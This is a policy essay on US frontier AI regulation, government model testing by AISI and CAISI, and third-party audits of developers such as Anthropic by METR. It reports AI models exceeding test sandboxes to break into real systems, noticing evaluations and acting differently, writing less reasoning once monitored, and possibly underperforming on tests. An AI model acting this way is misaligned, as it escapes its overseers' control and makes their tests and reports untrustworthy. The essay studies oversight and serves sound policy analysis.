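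The sponsors did narrow the preemption. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and verification, and incident reporting. Laws protecting children, laws on how people use AI and laws that apply to every business would survive. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits of AI companies, said in reactions collected by Capitol Releases that the narrower preemption should inspire confidence. The new version may be harsher in one respect, though. Trahan's summary no longer mentions an end date, and it names California's SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, the day the sponsors introduced it.

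In the Senate, the Republican majority leader John Thune, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what Senate aides and others told Reuters in September. Developers would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, the company could challenge the decision in federal court, and the law would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not agreed on how strong the government's power should be or who should run the safety tests, and they had not published a text.

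A third approach appeared on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a planned SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports, set civil penalties and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger protections. Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants to leave room for Utah to write its own safeguards. The sponsors are still asking for comments and have not yet published the bill. Congress has passed none of these proposals, and the state laws remain in force.

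### One national rule or several state rules

A frontier model is the same product in every state, and its worst failures would cross state borders. If California made developers change how they train a model, customers in Ohio, who had no vote on the law, would get the changed model too. The federal government also has weapons experts and secret intelligence that no state can match. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte adds the usual business argument that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. If ten states each required a separate $2 million audit, the total would hardly affect the largest developers but could matter to a company that had just crossed the threshold.

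So far, the patchwork of differing state laws is mostly hypothetical, at least for frontier safety. The three state laws are so alike that the FRONTIER Act can treat them as a group, and its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's. States have also passed laws, while Congress has only discussed doing so. They can correct mistakes sooner than Congress can, and they provide a second enforcer if a president loses interest.

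Timing strengthens the case for keeping state laws, at least for now. Khan warns that Congress can abolish state rules with one sentence, but a federal agency needs years to develop tests and hire people who can run them. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers' first federal frameworks would be due a year after the bill became law. If preemption began immediately, California's duties could end a year before federal ones replaced them.

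Congress could avoid the gap by making preemption conditional. State rules on incident reporting, for example, would lapse only once the federal agency had its own rules in force and the staff to handle the reports. Developers would eventually get one standard, and they would have a reason to lobby for a well-funded agency. States would still lose the power to set stricter limits, so this wouldn't satisfy people who value state experiments in themselves. Until a federal system is working, a national minimum that states can exceed seems the safer choice.

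### What OpenAI asks for

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws, add to them, and then preempt state laws on the same risks. Developers would have to assess severe risks, publish frameworks, hire an independent auditor every year, secure their unreleased weights and protect whistleblowers. They would get no blanket exemption from liability for severe harms.

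OpenAI also wants Congress to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing institute, permanent by law and give it more money and staff. Once CAISI was ready, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded.

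The document gives some grounds for suspecting that OpenAI designed these rules to suit itself. Khan observes that it spells out preemption far more fully than the tests and definitions that would replace state law. It does not define "severe risk", on which several duties depend. CAISI would work with the companies it is measuring to develop its methods for measuring how much AI is speeding up AI development. The duty to report incidents covers "deployed models", so it might not apply if an unreleased model broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised evaluation. This is a reasonable precaution, but it would also keep out rivals that could not get an evaluation quickly.

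Many of the burdens would also be familiar to OpenAI, which already has to publish a framework in California and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Agreeing to similar federal rules would therefore add little to its obligations, while avoiding stricter state laws could benefit the company greatly. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. Fifteen months later, it offered compulsory tests and audits, while still asking for preemption.

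However, a company that wanted only to avoid regulation would not have asked to remain liable for severe harms, or asked for compulsory evaluations in the same week that the White House settled for voluntary ones. OpenAI would deny CAISI a veto because a new and understaffed agency could hold back useful models for months without making anyone safer, and that concern deserves consideration. The deadline is harder to defend, because it lets developers benefit if Congress underfunds the agency. Congress could instead allow one extension for models that cross a high capability threshold, or have the developer pay for the extra testing staff.

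Developers do not all want the same rules. Khan notes that eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse deployments that fail government tests. This could also benefit Anthropic, since strict tests favour a company that already spends heavily on safety. A proposal that benefits its author may still be good policy, so lawmakers would do well to ask who gains from each clause and whether it would still make sense if a different company had suggested it.

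The bills give a rough idea of how much influence OpenAI has had. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is time-stamped the morning of 2 June, the day OpenAI published its blueprint, so the sponsors can hardly have copied the idea of federalizing state laws from the published document. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met congressional leaders that week, and earlier contacts may have mattered more. Since then, the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft have both kept preemption, which OpenAI wanted. But both would also let the government stop a model, a power that OpenAI's blueprint would have withheld from CAISI.

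## Testing models before they are used or released

A government with the power to stop a dangerous model still has to find out in time that the model is dangerous. It depends on tests, which researchers usually call evaluations, and on whoever has enough access to run them. Some tests measure what a model can do without its usual safeguards. Others measure how hard the safeguards are to get past, which requires the finished product. Alignment evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it has an opportunity to do otherwise, and they are informative only if the model treats the situation as real.

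### Three layers of testing

The testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models shows how differently a developer, an independent evaluator and a government institute work. Anthropic tests its models first, with access nobody else has, since its staff can examine a model at any stage of training and study its internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the audit of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored what the activity showed. Anthropic sees every result, while the public gets a summary in the system card, a document that accompanies the model. Other developers publish similar documents, such as Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which has sections on outside testing and on whether the model noticed tests or deliberately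 underperformed in them.

METR, the independent evaluator, had much less information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but its conclusions stayed the same. The reviewers expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

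An evaluator like METR can apply the same methods to competing companies. METR also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before deployment, in work cited by *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). That paper discusses outside assessors who work inside developers. Such assessors could see more than a written report contains, but they would still need the developer to give them access.

Giving testers deep access to a model brings its own risks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 runs of a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general-release models were off, and AISI had deliberately switched internet access on. In nine runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

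| | Developer | Independent evaluator | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything, including training data and the model's internals | Depends on the contract; may be only a written report | The model, sometimes without safeguards |
| Time | From early training until the launch date | Depends on the contract | Depends on the developer; up to 30 days under the US order |
| Special knowledge | How the company built the model | Methods it has used on several companies' models | Secret intelligence about weapons and attackers |
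| Who sees the result | The company; the public gets a summary | The developer; the public, if the developer permits | The developer and the government; the public gets part |

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK government set up AISI in 2023 as a research organisation, not a regulator, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, and this work covered their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. The American centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. That puts AISI's budget at roughly $80 million a year.

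AISI tests models both before and after release and gives its findings to developers, who use them to strengthen their safeguards. It works closely with experts from the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. A private evaluator would struggle to get this help, because much of what these agencies know about weapons and attackers is secret.

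The institute got past the safeguards of every system it tested. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that this is getting harder. The time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. This probably stops a lot of casual misuse, but several hours is not long for a criminal group.

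AISI cannot make a developer hand over a model, wait for the results, fix a fault or publish anything. Developers also do not have to wait when AISI is unable to test. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident with Mythos 5, and OpenAI released Astra during the pause. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume, after AISI had tightened limits on internet access, introduced live monitoring of tests and reviewed how it designs them.

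### The US centre

The American counterpart began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and, more recently, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

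No statute protects the centre, so an administration can reshape it at will. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding. The centre's current annual budget is a small fraction of the cost of training one leading model. According to ABC News, the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute now fills in.

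The centre used to publish some of its findings. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek performed worse than leading American models and were much easier to hijack. It needed no permission for that study because the models' weights were public. It later stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August 2026 members of Congress began to ask why. Some of its work still appears through partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that the company Scale published in October to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry.

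Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would have no way to tell because the centre publishes nothing. Like AISI, the centre cannot force a developer to submit a closed model or delay a release.

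### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which seemed able to find weaknesses in much of the world's software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell soon called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. Some officials publicly spoke of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. But a draft order in May already ruled out any licensing of models.

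The May draft of President Trump's executive order on AI would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off the signing on 21 May because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. On 2 June he signed a version that allows up to 30 days.

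The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Officials also had to work with developers over the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" that would get the model early to protect critical infrastructure. The order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

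The 30 days in the order come before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners". News reports usually describe them as coming before public release, which may be much later. If a developer gave a model to selected banks on 1 September and to the public on 1 November, the government's access could start on 2 August, three months before the public launch. Problems are easier to fix at that stage, but the developer may keep changing the model after the government has tested it.

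The order also covers less than a general safety test would. Only hacking ability can make a model "covered", so a model that was unusually helpful for making biological weapons but mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role. In a social media post on the day of the signing, the White House said it was not overseeing all new models, because that would chill free speech and innovation.

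Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called it a step in the right direction but worried about the NSA director's discretion. He thought the government could "weaponize" the policy against a company it was clashing with, such as Anthropic.

### The framework nobody can read

The government was already reviewing models before the framework existed. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing export controls on them. It then worked with the company on security before the models became available again. Officials also worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave them early access to a cyber model later that month.

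On 4 August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to go through the framework. The companies agreed to it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The administration said it did not plan to publish the framework, and it still had not done so on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

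The public knows about the framework only through people familiar with the meeting. It reportedly applies to closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days before release, in a version as close to launch-ready as possible. Officials from several agencies review it in a high-security environment that logs access in detail. Employees' access to the model is also limited during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, in which case the review would also briefly restrict internal deployment.

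Smaller developers complain that a few large companies are shaping the rules in private. Those that publish their models' weights are unsure whether they could submit a model, and they fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. However, being left out means fewer delays for a company trying to catch up. Excluding open-weight models is hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can recall them once they are released. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open models that most worry Washington, although their developers would be unlikely to submit them anyway.

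Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train their models on the answers, deliberately or by accident (as may have happened with Astra), and attackers would learn which weaknesses it considered most serious. Publishing a detailed threshold could also reveal something about the government's own hacking abilities. These risks justify hiding the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold, but they don't explain why the public can't know who runs a review, how a company qualifies as a trusted partner, or what happens after a bad result.

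People who disagree about how much to regulate AI objected to the secrecy of the arrangement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling", and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot work. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the job in public. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

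### Comparing results across countries

Two institutes can test the same model correctly and reach different conclusions because one makes more attempts. An agent that succeeds at a break-in on 2% of attempts has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, and about a 98% chance in 200. An institute that stops after 10 will probably report that the model can't do it, while one that makes 200 will probably report that it can. A minister who received only these conclusions would think that one institute had made a mistake.

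Government institutes work on this problem through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its 2025 exercise on agents brought together testers from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. The testers ran tasks from public benchmarks on open and closed models, in different languages and with different test settings. They were more interested in how these choices affected the results than in ranking the models.

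In February 2026 the network followed this with a consensus on automated evaluations, in which software runs the tests and scores the answers. Automated tests are easy to repeat many times, but a bad scoring rule affects every run. Institutes in different countries therefore need to share their settings and some raw transcripts as well as their scores. Qiao and colleagues similarly ask for evidence that other countries can compare, interpret and review.

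Some of the cooperation is between pairs of countries. In May 2026, AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to share research findings and work together on good evaluation practice, and in June the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on AI risks. Such agreements are easier to reach than a common standard, and they could save a small institute from repeating another's work. But an institute may be unable to share results it obtained under a confidentiality agreement with a developer.

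### Why a reassuring result may mean little

A short test favours the developer, because testers need time to learn how to get the most out of a model. They have to build tools for it, find out which instructions work and rule out faults in their own set-up. If they run out of time, they will probably underestimate what the model can do, so their score should count as a minimum.

Evaluators' dependence on the developer's goodwill also distorts the evidence in a less visible way. Readers see only the reviews that developers allowed evaluators to publish, and a developer can choose whom to invite next time. To its credit, Anthropic did not use its veto over METR's review. Publishing contract terms helps, and METR deserves credit for stating its own at the top of the review. It would help more if contracts let evaluators publish their conclusions without permission, with deletions only for secrets.

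Models increasingly notice they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning once it told them a monitor was watching.

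A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it normally would. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 therefore tried to count the transcripts in which the model's awareness of a test affected a real choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how the behaviour changed or by how much. Awareness might have made the model more careful, or more willing to break a rule because it thought nothing real was at stake.

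Tests can greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if it behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 5% when it does not. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers will observe misbehaviour in about 1.2% of cases (0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 5%). If the same model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, the true rate there will be close to 5%, about four times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 1.2% estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate. Testers need to make the scenarios more realistic, or measure how the behaviour changes when they add or remove clues that the model is being tested.

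Monitoring a model while people use it would catch some of what tests miss, but monitoring is also getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaviour, such as whether an agent's written reasoning reveals its plans. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

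### Voluntary or compulsory

On 8 December 2026 Microsoft called for compulsory government testing, as 21 countries have also done. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that developers, qualified third parties and, for the gravest risks, governments test models. The law would require a government test before the release of any model at the "true frontier". Microsoft wants governments to set the requirements and make the major decisions, but to build on methods that industry already uses.

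Authorities could respond to the results by first asking for more information or safeguards, and could go as far as restricting a developer's computing power. *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials could halt frontier releases by mid-2027, and that companies could not build AI designed to break encryption. *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) quotes the company's warning that "The AI sector will not save itself." Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that voluntary disclosure requirements were not enough, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026).

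Microsoft has commercial interests here too. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the heaviest duties would probably fall on their models before Microsoft's own. But Microsoft sells other companies' models through its cloud business, so a halted release could cost it money.

Voluntary testing has given AISI access to more than 30 systems, and the leading American companies agreed to the August framework. A developer may also speak more openly to testers who cannot punish it. If every finding could block a launch, the developer would probably involve its lawyers. But a developer can withdraw from voluntary testing when it becomes inconvenient, and a reckless developer may never take part.

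American testing is also less voluntary than its official description suggests. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the framework as voluntary "with mandatory implications". The government had already used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, so developers know that refusing to cooperate may bring similar treatment. A statute could at least specify which models it covers, how long a test may take and how a company can appeal. Londoño's concern is therefore a weaker argument against compulsory testing, because the government can use unwritten pressure even more easily against a company it dislikes.

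Lack of capacity is a more serious objection. A centre with $10 million a year and no permanent head could not reliably test every frontier model, and borrowing staff and methods from developers would make it depend on the companies it was supposed to check. Congress would have to fund the testers before the duty took effect, or limit it at first to a few models.

Some critics doubt that tests before release can be relied on this much. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) cites METR's view that testing abilities before deployment is no longer enough on its own, and adds that even a perfect test assesses a system at only one point in time. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that tests differ from real use and that competition discourages developers from looking too hard for problems. Given these limits, a government test could do harm if customers, judges or ministers mistook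 it for a certificate of safety.

A test that finds a dangerous ability is much stronger evidence than one that doesn't. If a model helps testers break into a well-protected system, it has that ability, whatever it would have done in another test. If it fails, the testers may have had too little time or the model may have deliberately underperformed. Compulsory tests are therefore worth having to catch dangerous models, provided that passing one does not excuse a developer from monitoring its model or from liability for harm. The case for them is strongest for hacking and biological weapons, where governments know things that companies don't, and weakest for alignment, where a model can behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

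The testing duty Microsoft proposes would begin before release, and under the American framework developers are asked to provide models that are nearly ready to launch. By then, developers may already have been using the models internally for some time. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July included an unreleased model, so a test just before its launch would have come too late. A legal duty to test should therefore begin before the first large-scale internal deployment, with a second, shorter test if the model changes substantially before release.

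## Checking that developers keep their commitments

An audit checks whether a company kept its safety commitments, without judging whether those commitments are adequate. Its findings can differ from the results of tests, which measure how a model behaves. A company can ignore its own safety framework and still have a model that does well in tests. It can also follow the framework fully and release a dangerous model because the framework required too little.

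| What the auditor examines | Evidence | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company ran the promised tests | Test logs, dates, settings and the exact version of the model | Staff tested an early version and never repeated the test on the final one |
| Whether the safeguards work | The auditor's own attempts to get past them, alarm records, a list of people who can switch them off | A monitor raises alarms that nobody reads |
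| Whether decisions followed the published rules | Minutes, drafts of the risk assessment, written objections, interviews | Executives approved a release before the safety committee had met |

Some of this work needs little knowledge of AI. Anyone who checked the dates in the test records could have found that Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late in 2024. Settling whether OpenAI broke its own rule when it kept working on Astra is much harder, but an auditor who had read the internal messages could at least establish what the company knew in early August.

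Who picks the records also matters. Suppose a developer made 500 decisions under its framework last year and broke its own rules in ten of them. An auditor who draws 50 decisions at random has about a 65% chance of catching at least one violation, and drawing 150 raises the chance to about 97%. If the developer chooses the 50, the chance may be zero.

Auditors can assess a developer's AI systems without waiting for a product launch. METR tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR (2026) concluded that for assessing the risk of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, reviewing a company at regular intervals was much more promising than reviewing one model on the day of its release.

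### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer NVIDIA. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

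1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company acts on them.

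This design is sensible in principle, and banks manage risk in much the same way. But the reports go no further than the board. The accord gives no public authority a right to see them, and a company that never hires an auditor faces no sanction. The last layer also depends on directors who can stand up to the chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, controls most of the company's shareholder votes, so he can replace its directors.

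The administration argues that the companies can govern themselves and that rules would slow them down. Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord leaves room for later laws, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. Companies can start on these standards at once, while Congress is still negotiating, and a later law could adopt whatever works. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start".

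The events around the signing make self-policing harder to defend. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Even an internal team that does its job well may change nothing if executives ignore its warnings.

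Other laws may give the accord a little force. Investors can sue a publicly traded company that misleads them, so advertising an independent audit that never took place would be risky. This deters lies about safety, but not weak audits that the company describes accurately.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic had versions of the second and third layers before it signed. In a 2025 pilot, its Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR then read the unredacted report and a draft of the team's review, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees.

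Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was the larger test. One section argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely because Anthropic's models probably have no strong hidden abilities, the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would probably have shown up, and safeguards would probably stop much of the rest. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is hardly independent because Anthropic develops Claude.

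In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this section for METR, working only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July had been low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This kind of reassurance weakens as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

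The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way to discover the mistake.

METR had much more access for two further documents, both published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI speeding up AI research had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of what Anthropic wrote. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly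 faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the company was to a factor of two.

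The public still can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic was concerned that the material could help other developers go faster. This concern is fair, but the removal would be easier to accept if a government body received the full version.

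METR has agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three of these section reviews since May, but criticised the argument each time. The May review, of an earlier report on automated research, found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR (2026) would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but later tests and the lack of any sign that the model had automated research persuaded it. This record could mean that METR always agrees in the end, or that the risk was low each time. The harder test will come when METR thinks a model is too dangerous and Anthropic wants to release it.

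Even preparing for a review can turn up problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems, and it reported three. In August, while collecting material for METR's review, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), these contained a fourth break-in. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

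### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A developer can influence an evaluator without paying it. METR did its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 unpaid, but Anthropic supplied most of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026).

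Anthropic has since loosened its control. From 15 October it gave six METR staff company computers, a place to work, and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk-assessment team has, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, though it had the right to redact confidential details from the November documents.

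Amodei had promised this access in September and compared it to that of supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. Anthropic can also withdraw any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

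Gyges is right that METR is no substitute for a regulator, but METR's work still has value because it has published findings that Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted to publicize. The remedy is to keep METR's access and remove the developer's power to end it, which only a law or a binding contract can do.

There is good evidence from pollution auditing that it matters who pays an auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

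Developers could likewise pay a levy into a fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. Most American proposals don't go this far. The FRONTIER Act would have the government license auditors, but very large developers would still hire them. California took a similar step in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Johnson (2026) in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Licences and registers can keep out incompetent auditors, but competent ones may still be lenient if they want the developer to hire them again.

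### Too few auditors and too few standards

If all six signatories of the accord look for external auditors at once, they will compete for a small group of people whom developers also want to hire. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer on California's frontier AI law, for example, had 18 writers and advisers. One has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives developers' incident reports. Strict rules on conflicts of interest would worsen the shortage in the short run. A reasonable compromise would be to bar people from auditing a recent employer and make them wait before taking a job at a company they have audited.

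Hiring more people would not be enough, because auditors also need clear claims to check and methods for checking them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of verification lags behind the discussion of it. Companies don't make claims about risk in a standard form that auditors could confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, whereas pollution auditors in Gujarat could measure what came out of a chimney.

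Cotra's objection is strong against audits that claim to certify a model as safe, but much weaker against checks on whether a test took place or who approved an exception. These checks could begin now. Ordinary auditors with some technical help could do much of the work, leaving the few specialists free to judge the safeguards and the argument about risk.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators. Johnson reports that Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether California should define an adequate audit and require evaluators to work inside the companies building the most powerful systems. It would be better for the state to define the audit first, because evaluators who work inside a company without an agreed list of things to check may spend most of their time on whatever its staff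 show them.

### California's "trust but verify" law

SB 53 holds large developers to their own safety frameworks. The idea behind it comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called its approach "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies then check their claims.

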